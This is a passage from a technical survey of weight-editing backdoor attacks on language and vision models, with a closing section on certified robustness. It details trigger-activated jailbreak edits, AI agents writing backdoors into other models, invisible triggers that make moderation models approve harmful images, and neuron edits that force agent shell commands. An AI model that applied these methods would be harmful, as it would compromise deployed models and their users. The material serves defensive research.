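$$P(y_1, \dots, y_n \mid x) = \prod_{t=1}^{n} P(y_t \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{t-1}).$$

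An edit that makes "Sure" the likely first token directly raises only the first factor. The later tokens still depend on the request and on what the model learned in safety training. *DualEdit* gives an example from a Llama 2 model edited with BadEdit. When a prompt containing the trigger asked for guidance on drunk driving, the model replied "Sure, I cannot provide guidance on how to drive a car" and went on to refuse.

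Researchers first widened the set of words that an edit aims at. More recent methods aim at the model's internal representations instead.

### Harmful additions to an ordinary task

*MEGen* (Qiu, Ma and colleagues, 2024) dealt with long answers but not with refusals. The attack was designed to make a model carry out an ordinary task, such as summarising a news story, and add harmful content whenever the trigger was present. A small language model picks an inconspicuous trigger word to suit each instruction. A MEMIT-style edit, built from 5 to 30 examples, then links that word and the one before it to a phrase that introduces the attacker's subject, and the edited model generates the rest freely. When the researchers requested a summary of a story about a former baseball pitcher, the output described him as dangerous and included a statement that he should be arrested.

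On Llama 2 7B, the attack success rate (ASR) was at least 99.8% for film reviews and between 91.6% and 98.0% for summaries. On factual questions it was about 94% with up to 20 examples, but 62.8% with 30. When the task was to pick out names in news text, the attack nearly always worked for places and organisations but almost never for people. Untriggered inputs produced the harmful content at most 1.4% of the time. Summary quality hardly changed: a standard score for word overlap with reference summaries fell from 28.0 to between 27.0 and 27.6. On Baichuan2 7B, the ASR was 99.8% for film reviews and 83.1% for factual questions.

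An opening phrase may have been enough here because the requests were harmless, so the model's refusal training had little reason to interfere.

### Several ways of saying yes

A jailbreak is a method of getting a model to answer requests that its developers trained it to refuse. Chen, Zhang and Pei (2025), in *Injecting Universal Jailbreak Backdoors into LLMs in Minutes*, built a backdoor that jailbreaks the model on any request containing the trigger. Their method, JailbreakEdit, uses ROME's rank-one formula with a different target, a layer output chosen to make several acceptance phrases likely at once across many harmful prompts. They assume that such an output represents agreement in general.

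With four phrases, the edited Llama 2 7B complied with 62.9% of harmful requests when the trigger was present and 10.9% when it was absent. The original model complied with 10.1% without the trigger. The triggered rate was 76.2% for ChatGLM2 6B and 86.8% for Vicuna 7B, but Vicuna had already answered 39.5% of the requests before editing, and editing raised its untriggered rate to 47.5%.

Chen and colleagues compared their method, JailbreakEdit, with ROME and MEMIT edits that targeted only "Sure". On three sets of requests to Llama 2, ROME's success rate ranged from 37% to 67% and MEMIT's from 54% to 60%. JailbreakEdit reached 61% to 64% with four phrases and 69% to 75% with sixteen. A model backdoored through poisoned training reached 89%, but nearly all its answers were one sentence long. They also found that edits with few phrases sometimes produced answers that complied at first and then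 refused.

### Safety fallback

*DualEdit*, presented at ICLR in 2026, calls this failure "safety fallback". The model begins with an affirmative phrase and then goes back to refusing. After edits with the older methods, the probability of refusal words often rose between about the 10th and 27th tokens of the answer.

DualEdit therefore pursues two aims at once. Let $\delta$ be a change to the layer's output at the trigger $b$, $Y^+$ a set of affirmative expressions and $Y^-$ a set of refusals. The method looks for the $\delta$ that minimises

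$$\mathcal{L}(\delta) = -\sum_{y \in Y^+} \log P_\delta(y \mid x \oplus b) \;+\; \lambda \sum_{y \in Y^-} \log P_\delta(y \mid x \oplus b),$$

where $x \oplus b$ is the request with the trigger. The first term is essentially JailbreakEdit's objective. The second gets smaller as refusals become less likely. The weight $\lambda$ is set from the unedited model so that the two terms start out at a comparable size. The method also groups the many ways of agreeing and refusing into a few clusters, because a long list of separate targets would pull the edit in conflicting directions. The rank-one formula then writes the result into the weights.

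The experiments compared DualEdit with BadEdit, ROME, MEMIT and JailbreakEdit on Llama 2 7B, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B, using three sets of harmful requests. According to the first version of the paper, Jiang, Zhao and colleagues (2025), *Mitigating Safety Fallback in Editing-based Backdoor Injection on LLMs*, DualEdit's attack success was on average 9.98 percentage points higher than the best rival's, and its fallback rate 10.88 points lower. The gain in success varied widely. On Llama 3.1, DualEdit gained 21 points for one set of requests but did 2 points worse than MEMIT on another. On the smaller Llama 3.2 3B, DualEdit had the highest success rate but more fallback than JailbreakEdit on all three sets.

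The edits mostly preserved general ability. The average score over seven benchmarks rose by 0.5 points for Llama 2 and fell by 1.9 points for Llama 3.1 and 3.0 points for Qwen2.5. However, Qwen2.5 lost 7.1 points on a set of hard science questions.

The fallback rates are harder to interpret. The paper defines the rate as the share of outputs that open affirmatively and later contain a contrast or a refusal. For Llama 3.1 on one set, DualEdit had a success rate of 88.1% and a fallback rate of 28.4%. These add up to more than 116%, so at least 16% of the answers counted as both successes and fallbacks. The unedited Llama 2 had fallback rates between 85% and 96%, which suggests that the measure also picks up plain refusals.

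### Steering vectors

Yin, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Compiling Activation Steering into Weights via Null-Space Constraints for Stealthy Backdoors*, stopped aiming at words altogether. Their starting point was activation steering, which changes a model's behaviour by adding a fixed vector to its internal state while it runs. To find a vector for compliance, they recorded the model's internal vectors on harmless prompts, which it answers, and on harmful prompts, which it refuses. With $\mu_b$ and $\mu_h$ as the two averages, the steering vector is

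$$z = \frac{\mu_b - \mu_h}{\|\mu_b - \mu_h\|}.$$

Replacing the internal vector $h$ with $h + \alpha z$ makes the model more compliant, and $\alpha$ sets by how much. The drawbacks of using this as a backdoor are that the attacker would have to control the software that runs the model and that the change would affect every input. Yin and colleagues' method, SteerEdit, changes the second feed-forward matrix in a range of layers so that the matrix itself adds $\alpha z$ when it receives the trigger's key.

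Yang, Cai and colleagues (2026) took a similar approach in *Rejection-to-Acceptance Transition*. They object that phrase-based methods depend heavily on how many phrases the attacker includes, and need more resources as that number grows. Their edit moves the model's internal representation from a region associated with refusal to one associated with acceptance.

### The null-space constraint

Every linear edit leaks onto other keys, and a push towards compliance that leaked widely would remove refusals for everyone. SteerEdit tries to prevent this with a hard constraint. Let the columns of $K_0$ be keys recorded from prompts without the trigger, both harmless and harmful, and let the columns of $K$ be keys recorded with it. The edit $\Delta$ should satisfy

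$$\Delta K = \alpha Z, \qquad \Delta K_0 = 0,$$

where every column of $Z$ is $z$. The second condition means that each row of $\Delta$ is orthogonal to every recorded ordinary key. Vectors with that property form the left null space of $K_0$.

A singular value decomposition, $K_0 = U \Sigma V^\top$, finds this space. The columns of $U$ are directions, and the singular values in $\Sigma$ measure how strongly the ordinary keys use each one. Collect the directions with singular value zero in a matrix $Q$ and set $P = QQ^\top$. Multiplying by $P$ removes everything that lies along the directions ordinary keys use. If the edit has the form $\Delta = \tilde\Delta P$, then

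$$\Delta K_0 = \tilde\Delta P K_0 = 0$$

for any choice of $\tilde\Delta$. The method then chooses $\tilde\Delta$ by least squares, minimising $\|\tilde\Delta P K - \alpha Z\|^2 + \lambda \|\tilde\Delta P\|^2$, where $\lambda$ now penalises large edits.

With a single trigger key $k$, the solution reduces to a rank-one edit, and any other key $q$ receives this share of the full push $\alpha z$:

$$\ell(q) = \frac{k^\top P q}{k^\top P k + \lambda}.$$

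Apart from $\lambda$, this is ROME's leak formula with $P$ in place of $C^{-1}$. ROME scales down the directions that ordinary text uses heavily, whereas SteerEdit removes them. If ordinary text uses only the first direction in the earlier two-dimensional example, the leak from the trigger $(0.6, 0.8)$ onto the ordinary key $(1, 0)$ is zero, compared with 0.93% before. But with $\lambda = 0$, the unusual key $(0, 1)$ receives $0.8/0.64$, or 125%, of the push. The constraint does not protect inputs that use directions missing from the recorded sample.

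The guarantee is also only approximate in practice. Few singular values of real activations are exactly zero, so the method treats the smallest ones as zero. If $\sigma$ is the largest of these, the effect on the recorded keys satisfies $\|\Delta K_0\| \le \sigma \|\Delta\|$, which is small but not zero. The sample consisted of 10,000 harmless and 256 harmful prompts. Yin and colleagues recorded keys only at the last token of each prompt, but the edited matrix acts at every token. They acknowledge that the guarantee may weaken when real inputs differ from the sample.

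Even so, the constraint made a large difference. On Llama 3 8B, the full method had an attack success rate of 53.5% with the trigger and 2.3% without it. Without the constraint, the rates were 65.5% and 63.7%, so the trigger hardly mattered. The choice of trigger could also undo the benefit. When the trigger was the common word "here", the rates were 65.9% with it and 61.3% without it.

The main results below come from StrongREJECT, a set of 288 harmful requests with its own scoring rubric. Each cell gives three percentages: the ASR with the trigger, the ASR without it, and the share of general ability the model kept, averaged over tests of instruction following, truthfulness and arithmetic.

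| Method | Llama 2 7B | Llama 3 8B | Qwen2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| ROME | 10.3 / 0.0 / 90.9 | 26.5 / 3.5 / 85.9 | 9.9 / 4.5 / 97.7 |
| JailbreakEdit | 38.5 / 1.0 / 70.7 | 26.7 / 2.1 / 70.1 | 30.2 / 6.3 / 69.3 |
| DualEdit | 60.1 / 1.4 / 95.7 | 37.2 / 2.4 / 95.7 | 39.9 / 6.5 / 86.2 |
| Fine-tuning | 41.0 / 0.4 / 86.7 | 44.7 / 0.1 / 81.2 | 51.6 / 0.8 / 92.2 |
| SteerEdit | 60.0 / 1.0 / 97.0 | 53.5 / 2.3 / 98.6 | 45.7 / 6.3 / 97.2 |

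SteerEdit's advantage is that it combined a high success rate with little loss of ability on all three models. DualEdit matched its success rate on Llama 2, and fine-tuning beat it on Qwen2.5 while leaking less. Three defences that filter the input or add a safety reminder to the prompt cut SteerEdit's success rate on Llama 3 from 53.5% to between 10.6% and 14.5%, still well above the clean model's 1.0%.

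### A single coordinate

*SAFETYEDIT* (October 2026) tests whether an edit must target a whole direction. Its method, SafetyEdit, targets a single coordinate inside a feed-forward layer that earlier research had linked to refusal. This coordinate has a separate value at each token, and the researchers found that they had to control it throughout the prompt. Setting it directly at all the prompt's tokens made Llama 3.1 8B give harmful answers to 96.9% of 32 test requests, compared with 31.2% when they set it at only four tokens near the boundary of the user's message.

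The edit does this by changing attention weights in early layers. When the trigger appears, these weights add a marker to the information that later tokens read, and the marker shifts the chosen coordinate. Removing the marker while the model ran cut attack success from 91.7% to 8.3%. Although the target is small, the edit changes many entries in the attention matrices. Accuracy on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, changed by at most 0.3 points on the four main models.

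The researchers also rebuilt SteerEdit, and their results suggest that whether the edit stays inactive without the trigger depends on the model and the inputs. On Llama 3.1 8B, the rebuilt edit raised the rate of harmful answers without the trigger by 13.1 points on one set of requests. On the Qwen3 models, they could not produce an edit that responded selectively to the trigger, possibly because ordinary keys are arranged differently there. This was a rival group's reconstruction, and Yin and colleagues had tested Qwen2.5, so the Qwen3 result isn't a direct failure to replicate.

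### How the choice of judge changes the results

It is easy to check whether a model answered "Sports" in a classification task, but with free text someone has to decide what counts as success. Qiu and colleagues searched the answers for keywords, gave those without a match to GPT-4, and had people review the ones that still didn't count as successes. Since people reviewed only apparent failures, their review could only raise the success rate. The same procedure found almost no harmful content in untriggered answers, so false hits were probably rare.

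JailbreakEdit and DualEdit used a classifier that sorts answers into six types, and counted the answers that appeared to follow the instruction. Such an answer can still be useless to the attacker. In one of DualEdit's examples, a JailbreakEdit model answered the question about drunk driving with tips for driving safely while sober.

StrongREJECT's rubric scores an answer on whether it refuses and on how specific and convincing it is. Yin and colleagues had GPT-4o mini apply the rubric, and separately counted answers that opened with a phrase such as "Sure" or "Here are". For JailbreakEdit on Llama 2, the success rate was 38.5% under the rubric and 42.6 points higher, or about 81%, when measured by opening phrase.

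*SAFETYEDIT* applied three judges to the same answers, from Llama 3.1 8B on 100 harmful requests with the trigger present.

| Method | Appears to comply (six-type classifier) | Contains harmful content (Llama Guard) | Mean StrongREJECT score, 0–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| JailbreakEdit | 94% | 50% | 5.0 |
| DualEdit | 85% | 72% | 47.9 |
| SteerEdit, rebuilt | 60% | 73% | 63.8 |
| SafetyEdit | 80% | 89% | 77.5 |

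JailbreakEdit ranks first by the classifier and last by the rubric. The unedited model scored 5.5 on the rubric without any trigger, so by that measure JailbreakEdit's backdoor didn't help the attacker. Damage to the model may be part of the reason, since the same edit lowered Llama 3.1 8B's MMLU score by 15.8 points. The result covers only one model, and Yin and colleagues found JailbreakEdit weak but still somewhat effective on three others.

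DualEdit's 10-point gain is thus a gain in apparent compliance. Some of it seems to carry over to useful answers, since DualEdit also scored 10 to 22 points higher than JailbreakEdit under the rubric on every model Yin and colleagues tested.

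## Edits found by search and edits written by language models

Nearly all the edits described so far needed someone who understood transformers well to derive a formula, choose the layers and collect the statistics used to preserve the model's ordinary behaviour. Researchers have since automated much of that work with search and, in 2026, with language models that edit other models' weights.

### From handcrafting to automatic search

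In *Handcrafted Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*, Hong, Carlini and Kurakin (2021) inserted backdoors into trained image classifiers by changing the weights directly. They used no poisoned data and, according to Liu and colleagues' classification, no gradient steps, so they had to design the change themselves. BadEdit and its successors supplied general formulas, but a person still had to choose the layer and prepare the background data.

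Tanveer automated the choice of where to edit. The attack starts from a piece of text that the model should produce after the trigger. Gradients show which row of which weight matrix has the most influence on the probability of that text. The search shifts that row slightly, measures again and repeats. Each step has the form

$$w' = w - \alpha\,\sigma_w\,\hat{g},$$

where $w$ is the chosen row, $\sigma_w$ is the standard deviation of its entries, $\hat{g}$ is the direction of the gradient and $\alpha$ sets the size of the step. The search is greedy, so it may get stuck.

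Tanveer tried it on 18 checkpoints with 124 million to 31.3 billion parameters. In most runs, the target text was a single short marker word.

| Outcome | Checkpoints |
|---|---|
| Produced the target at the default step size | GPT-2, Phi-2, Phi-4-mini, Llama 3.2 3B, Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B, Qwen3 8B, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama 8B |
| Only with larger steps | OLMo 2 7B, gpt-oss-20b |
| Only with a different trigger | Gemma 2 2B |
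| Never | Qwen2.5 3B, Qwen2.5 7B, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen 1.5B, StableLM 2 1.6B, Gemma 4 31B, Mamba-2 2.7B, RWKV-7 2.9B |

The failures do not show that those seven models resist editing. The Mamba-2 run stopped after 108 steps and the Gemma 4 run after 1,000, while runs on other models lasted 5,000. RWKV-7 had a different target text. Editing Gemma 2 failed with one trigger but succeeded with three others.

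The successes are also weaker than an attack success rate (ASR) would suggest. Tanveer counted a success when the exact marker appeared somewhere in one generated answer, and most of the results come from a single run. The best case was the Phi-2 edit described earlier, which took 300 steps and five and a half minutes and changed roughly 5,600 parameters. Phi-4-mini also produced the marker, but its perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts ordinary text, rose from 33 to 10,894, which left it useless in a way any user would notice. Of the six edited models that Tanveer compared with their originals on ordinary prompts, only Phi-2 stayed within the paper's limit for change.

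Longer outputs were harder to produce. When the target was text formatted as a request to use a software tool, the search produced it exactly in only three of ten checkpoints. It failed on Phi-2 even after 10,000 steps. Tanveer also tried random changes and a search guided by reinforcement learning on GPT-2, Phi-2 and Phi-4-mini. Neither method produced the marker within 500 steps, so the original search seems to have worked because it used gradients.

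### Weight-space programming

In early November 2026, Takehi, Teoh and colleagues gave GPT-6 Astra the weights of other neural networks and asked it to interpret or change them (*Sparks of Weight-Space Programming*, 2026). They call this weight-space programming. According to *WeightBench* (2026), it differs from earlier model editing in that nobody prescribes an algorithm. The language model examines the weights, runs numerical analyses if needed, and works out what to change.

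Astra read the 17,253 weights of a small network and worked out that it plays the video game Breakout. It also wrote game-playing networks from scratch that beat networks trained for 100 million steps. In the best-known experiment, it changed 0.016% of the weights of Qwen3.5-0.8B, a small language model, and raised the model's score on a math test from 7.9% to 48.1%.

According to *Edits Without Abilities* (2026), almost all of that last gain came from letting the model finish its answers, 93% of which had originally run into the length limit because the model kept repeating itself. Takehi and colleagues had themselves found that Astra could barely improve Gemma 3 270M, a model that rarely loops, and concluded that editing could remove an obstacle to an ability but could not add a missing one. *Weight-Space Programming* (Maier, 2026) adds that some of their eight experiments rest on three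 or four correct answers to toy problems.

This limit offers little protection against backdoors, because a backdoor seldom needs a new ability. A model that sorts news articles can already answer "Sports", and the edit only has to change when it does so. Tests on benign tasks also suggest this. *Weight-Space Programming Writes In-Context Learning and Matches Fine-Tuning in Language Models* (2026) tested edits written by language models on six tasks. The edits performed about as well as fine-tuning on the same examples and changed between 0.002% and 0.9% of the parameters. However, the edits did not carry over to differently worded prompts, and the main backdoor studies all tested their text models with fixed prompt templates.

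### Editors that cannot run the target

Wang and colleagues set the strictest conditions. They gave each editor the target's weights and a plain-language description of the backdoor. The editor had no task examples, could not run the target or compute gradients, and received no test results. For the image models, it could consult public reference material.

Five editors were tested on three targets: a digit classifier with about 235,000 parameters, a larger network, ResNet-18, that classifies small photographs, and the fine-tuned Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct news classifier from the earlier comparison of routes. The trigger was a white square in the corner of the image for the first two and an added word for the third. Each cell below gives the ASR followed by the clean accuracy.

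| Editor | Digits | Photographs | News |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 0.58% / 94.99% | 1.29% / 91.96% | 0.94% / 94.79% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 100% / 94.99% | 100% / 90.53% | 100% / 94.50% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 100% / 94.99% | 100% / 83.54% | 0.88% / 94.45% |
| Kimi-V3 | 100% / 94.99% | 100% / 85.83% | 0.94% / 80.73% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 100% / 94.99% | 100% / 69.47% | 3.45% / 75.52% |
| Tencent Hy4 | 100% / 94.99% | 1.29% / 91.60% | 0.99% / 94.75% |

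The digit classifier was an easy target. Each pixel has its own weights in such a network, and the corner of a digit image is almost always black, so an editor can change the corner pixels' weights without affecting ordinary images. Astra needed to change only six numbers. The editors' results differed much more on the news classifier, because a word has no comparable fixed set of input weights and its effect has to pass through many layers. Only Astra succeeded there, by changing 119,300 parameters.

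The size of an edit did not reliably predict its effects. Tencent Hy4 changed 11.3 million of the news classifier's parameters without creating a backdoor. Of the four edits that worked on the photographs, DeepSeek's was the smallest but did the most damage. The edited network labelled 24.4% of ordinary images from other classes as aeroplanes.

Astra's result shows that such an edit is possible but not how often a request for one would succeed, because Wang and colleagues lack complete records of the attempts. The task was also narrow. Wang and colleagues compared the model's scores for four labels instead of having it write freely, and the trigger was always the last word of the article, at a fixed distance from the answer. In notes on a Qwen edit, Sol proposed using that fixed position to recognise the trigger. Nobody has tested whether Astra's backdoor works when the word appears elsewhere.

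### Editors that can test their work

The DeepSeek model that failed on the news classifier did far better when it could observe its target. Liu and colleagues used a version of DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, set to low reasoning effort, to edit Qwen3.5-0.8B, Llama 3.2 1B and SmolLM3 3B. The backdoor had to make the target label positive reviews as negative when a lone symbol followed the prompt's final cue. The editor had about 770 labelled reviews and could record the target's internal vectors, do linear algebra on them and test candidate edits. It had no gradients, editing formula or hint about which layer to change. Liu and colleagues ran 18 sessions, three for each model on each of two sets of reviews, IMDb films and Yelp businesses.

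An edit had to pass a hidden check on 256 reviews before the editor could submit it. The researchers then reloaded the edited weights without the editor and tested them on more than 4,000 reviews from each set. ASR averaged 99.2% on the kind of review used for editing and 97.6% on the other kind. Clean accuracy rose by an average of 0.3 percentage points. Scores on seven general multiple-choice tests barely changed, and arithmetic scores fell by 0.9 to 1.7 points, depending on how strictly the researchers graded answer format.

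They also measured leakage to near-triggers such as the doubled symbol. Let $\Delta e_{c,y}$ be the increase in the error rate, from the original model to the edited one, on reviews of class $y$ with near-trigger $c$. Their measure of leakage is the worst case,

$$L = \max\big(0,\; \max_{c,\,y} \Delta e_{c,y}\big).$$

| Edited with → tested on | ASR | Mean leakage, percentage points |
|---|---|---|
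| IMDb → IMDb | 98.6% | 3.7 |
| IMDb → Yelp | 98.1% | 3.1 |
| Yelp → Yelp | 99.8% | 3.6 |
| Yelp → IMDb | 97.0% | 9.9 |

Yelp reviews are shorter and more uniform than film reviews, so an editor that works from them has less exposure to the varied text its edit should leave unaffected. Some runs were also poor, which the averages don't show. One edit made with Yelp reviews leaked 17 points when tested on film reviews, and another had an ASR of only 75.6% on film reviews.

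The edits became selective mainly through testing. The editor's first attempts already flipped an average of 67% to 90% of the triggered reviews, depending on the model, but they leaked 25 to 55 points. The editor revised its work in 17 of the 18 sessions, and the final edits leaked less than 4 points on average for Qwen and about the same for the other models. This suggests that feedback can make up for a weaker editor, although the comparison with Wang and colleagues is loose because the tasks and target models also differed.

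The editor put its final edit in the last transformer block in 17 sessions, without being told to. In early layers, the model represents the symbol almost identically in any context. By the last block, attention has added the context, so the trigger is easier to tell apart from its near-misses. BadEdit, by contrast, became less effective in the last few layers of GPT-2 XL. The position of the trigger probably explains the difference. BadEdit's trigger could be anywhere in the text, so later attention layers had to carry its effect to the answer, whereas here the trigger came directly before the answer.

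In 17 sessions the editor added rank-one changes with the structure of a ROME edit, but it built the detector from a few hundred reviews instead of a large sample of ordinary text. In the remaining session, on Llama 3.2 1B, it rewrote one neuron, similar to the stealth edits of Sutton and colleagues. This edit changed 6,144 parameters, or 0.0005% of the model, and leaked no more than 0.05 points. It is the cleanest result in the study, but it comes from a single session.

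### Invisible triggers in images

In *TrojanMaxxing*, Dabholkar, Patel and colleagues (2026) moved from text classification to vision-language models, which take an image and a written prompt and reply in text. Agents running Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Mythos 5.2 made the edits. Each agent had to design the trigger as well as the edit, and the trigger could change each pixel by at most four brightness levels, too little for a person to see. The agents had a small set of sample images, could run the target model, and received overall scores from a private test set.

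Three of the five targets were content moderation models, and the edit had to make them approve harmful images. ASR on three benchmarks was between 93% and 100%, and clean performance changed by at most 0.02 on a scale from 0 to 1. The backdoor also worked under moderation policies that the agents had not seen. The other two targets read text in images, and the edit had to make them answer "1337" to any question. One did so on every triggered image. The other did so on 96% to 100% of triggered images in two benchmarks but on 78% of scanned receipts, where long, narrow images garbled the forced answer.

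Two of the moderation models write out a structured reply, so one forced token was not enough. The agents solved this with a chain of neurons, each responsible for one token. In the feed-forward layers of these models, a neuron's contribution for an internal vector $h$ is

$$\phi(w_g \cdot h)\,(w_u \cdot h)\,w_d,$$

where $\phi$ is a function that is close to zero for strongly negative inputs. The contribution vanishes unless both factors are active. If one factor responds to the trigger and the other to the current position in the reply, the neuron adds its token only at the right moment.

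The two agents edited the same moderation model, ShieldGemma 2, in different ways. Opus 5.5 changed the last layer so that the trigger directly favoured the "safe" verdict. Mythos 5.2 changed the part that processes images so that its output for a triggered image resembled its output for a blank grey one, which the rest of the model correctly classified as safe.

Dabholkar and colleagues rounded the edited weights to 4 or 8 bits, a common way to make models smaller. The backdoor that Opus 5.5 put into ShieldGemma 2 survived both levels of rounding. Several other edited models began to give malformed or wrong answers to ordinary inputs, although the unedited models still worked after the same rounding. An attacker who expects users to compress a model would have to allow for this damage.

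### Commands for agents

A language model used as an agent can run commands on a computer, so even a short forced output can do serious harm. Zeng, Severi and colleagues at Microsoft studied this case in *Lazare, veni foras* (November 2026). Their attack, Lazarus, rewrites a few dormant neurons (neurons whose removal hardly changes the model's predictions) in the last feed-forward layer. Each rewritten neuron adds one token of the attacker's command when the trigger appears, so a command of $P$ tokens takes about $P$ neurons. Claude Code, a coding agent running Opus 4.5, came up with the central idea in February 2026, but Lazarus itself is a fixed method with optional gradient refinement.

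| Target | Neurons edited | Recorded agent sessions used | ASR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nemotron-Terminal-8B | 7 | 23 | 98.8% |
| Nemotron-Terminal-8B | 7 | 2,405 | 99.7% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 6 | 23 | 51.0% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 6 | 2,393 | 83.7% |

Neither model produced the command in the harmless sessions tested. The paper's abstract calls the 27-billion-parameter model "equally vulnerable", which overstates these results, but an attack that works half the time is still a serious problem for someone who runs an agent every day. Zeng and colleagues also report success on Gemma 4 31B, where Tanveer's search had failed. The edited model produced the exact action 40% of the time on an agent format that the edit had not used.

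A forced command causes damage only if something executes it. Tanveer notes that the surrounding software may reject the tool requests in the gradient experiments or ask for permission. Zeng and colleagues agree that the agent's permissions limit the damage. They argue that a short command can fetch a longer program, so the number of edited neurons does not limit what an attacker can do once an agent has shell and network access. Microsoft's *Detecting sleeper agents hiding in AI model neurons* (2026) presented the attack and reported that AI agents can also detect such edits.

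### Cost, skill and model size

| Study | Who or what designed the edit | Information used | Largest target with a success | Time and reported cost per edit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tanveer | Gradient search | Gradients | gpt-oss-20b, 20.9 billion parameters | 5.5 minutes for Phi-2 |
| Wang and colleagues | Language model | Weights and vocabulary | 0.5 billion | – |
| Liu and colleagues | Language model | Labelled reviews, internal vectors, test scores | 3 billion | 16.5 minutes, $1.74 |
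| Dabholkar and colleagues | Language model | Sample images, target's outputs, test scores | 4.3 billion | 1 to 2.4 hours for moderation models, $10 to $29 |
| Zeng and colleagues | Researchers with a coding agent | 23 to about 2,400 agent sessions | 31 billion | – |

The dollar figures cover charges for using the editor but not the researchers' time, which was considerable. Liu and colleagues built a workspace with eight special tools and a hidden check, and Dabholkar and colleagues wrote their agents a general method for proposing, testing and revising edits. A person with no knowledge of machine learning who asked a chatbot for a backdoor would have neither. The editor's provider may also intervene, but this was not a strong barrier in *TrojanMaxxing*, where Anthropic's safety filters stopped one of eight runs.

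Low resource requirements are also less of a change than they seem. An attacker who can write to the weights can usually also fine-tune the model, and in Wang and colleagues' experiments, fine-tuning on poisoned data worked just as well on the news classifier and needed less than 14 gigabytes of graphics memory. The saving is mainly in expertise, because Liu and colleagues' editor determined the layer and the update automatically, while BadEdit had needed specialists for those steps.

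It is disputed whether language models have any skill at editing weights that people lack. Goedecke (2026), in *LLMs are not superhuman at reading and writing neural network weights*, argues that a smart human researcher could have done everything Takehi and colleagues reported. Barry (2026), in *Can a Linear Program Do Weight-Space Programming?*, supports this for the mathematics edit, which took Astra about eight hours. A standard optimisation method took a few minutes and changed an eighth as many weights, although Barry had Astra's solution to learn from. Few potential attackers are smart machine-learning researchers, so a language model that is only as good as a competent specialist still makes backdoors easier to create.

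None of these studies edited a model as large as those that leading developers now release. The largest target had about 31 billion parameters, while DeepSeek-V3, an open model from 2024, already had 671 billion. The methods might be expected to scale, because a larger model has more spare neurons and the formula for a single-neuron edit is the same at any size. But with 23 recorded sessions, Lazarus worked about half as often on the 27-billion-parameter model as on the 8-billion-parameter one, and BadEdit also seemed to need more examples for larger models. Tanveer's results show no clear trend with size, since Qwen3 8B produced the marker and Qwen2.5 7B did not. An editor that tests its work must also sometimes run the target thousands of times, which takes far more compute for a very large model.

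## What a certificate over inputs guarantees

All the attacks described so far change a model's parameters. The best-known certificates for language models instead assume that the parameters stay fixed and the attacker can change only the input.

### The statement and its quantifiers

Let $g_\theta(x)$ be the decision that a system with parameters $\theta$ makes on the input $x$. Let $D(x, x')$ be the distance between two inputs, for instance the number of tokens in which they differ. An input-space certificate with radius $R$ is the statement

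$$\text{for every } x' \text{ with } D(x, x') \le R: \quad g_\theta(x') = g_\theta(x).$$

The statement fixes the parameters and the input $x$, and only $x'$ varies. The radius therefore applies to one input and one model, and a new input needs a new calculation. *Certified Robustness under Heterogeneous Perturbations via Hybrid Randomized Smoothing* (Delattre, Wu and colleagues, 2026) defines the certified radius as the largest $R$ for which the statement holds. In practice, researchers compute a smaller value that they can prove.

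A certificate of radius 2 covers every variant of a message in which two tokens differ, including any that an attacker with full knowledge of the weights would pick. No test could establish the same thing, because with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, a 20-token message has almost two trillion variants in which exactly two tokens differ.

The decision has to come from a short list, such as "positive" and "negative". For a chatbot, researchers usually either reduce the reply to "refuses" or "complies", or certify a filter that screens prompts.

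A certificate shows only that the prediction $g_\theta(x)$ stays the same for inputs near $x$, so the prediction may still be wrong. A model that answered "Sports" to everything would have an unlimited radius. Papers therefore report certified accuracy, the share of test inputs on which the model is right and the radius is at least a given size. Even when the prediction is right for $x$, it can be wrong for a nearby input. For example, a radius of 1 can include a version of a film review with "not" in a crucial place, which should change the answer.

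### Randomized smoothing

An ordinary neural network can switch its answer abruptly between two nearly identical inputs, which makes such a statement hard to prove. Randomized smoothing, in the form that Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter gave it for images in 2019, replaces the single answer with a vote. The smoothed model adds random Gaussian noise to many copies of the image, runs an ordinary classifier (the backbone) on each copy, and returns the most common answer. If that answer wins a share $p_A$ of the votes and the noise has standard deviation $\sigma$, it cannot change within

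$$R = \sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p_A),$$

where $\Phi^{-1}$ is the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution and distance is Euclidean. With $p_A = 0.95$ and $\sigma = 0.5$, the radius is about 0.82.

The proof works because the noisy copies of $x$ and of a nearby $x'$ come from distributions that largely overlap. Within the overlap, the backbone receives the same images and returns the same outputs, whatever function it computes. An attacker can change votes only outside the overlap, and the formula bounds how many. The formula depends on the backbone only through $p_A$, so the method works for networks too large to analyse directly.

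### Keeping a random subset of tokens

Gaussian noise has no direct equivalent for tokens, so the usual text version hides some of them. This method, ablation, comes from Levine and Feizi's 2020 work on image pixels, and Zeng and colleagues applied it to words in 2021 under the name RanMASK. The smoothed model keeps a random subset of $s$ of the $n$ tokens, hides the others, runs the backbone, and repeats this many times before taking the vote. *CluCERT* (Wang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) gives the short proof of the bound.

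Suppose $x'$ differs from $x$ in $d$ positions, and apply the same random subset to both. If the subset misses all $d$ positions, the two shortened texts are identical and the backbone gives them the same answer. The probability of this is the number of subsets that avoid the changed positions divided by the number of all subsets:

$$\rho(d) = \binom{n-d}{s} \Big/ \binom{n}{s}.$$

Only the remaining share of samples, $1 - \rho(d)$, can vote differently. In the worst case, every one of them voted for the top answer before and votes against it now, so

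$$p_A(x') \ge p_A(x) - \big(1 - \rho(d)\big).$$

The top answer keeps its majority as long as the right-hand side exceeds one half. With more than two possible answers, it still wins if its lead over the runner-up exceeds $2(1 - \rho(d))$, because each vote it loses may go to the runner-up.

Take a message of 20 tokens, of which the smoothed model keeps 5, and suppose the top answer wins 95% of the votes.

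| Changed tokens | Chance that a sample misses them all | Chance of a hit | 0.95 minus the chance of a hit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.750 | 0.250 | 0.700 |
| 2 | 0.553 | 0.447 | 0.503 |
| 3 | 0.399 | 0.601 | 0.349 |

The last column stays above 0.5 for two changes and falls below it for three, so the certified radius is 2.

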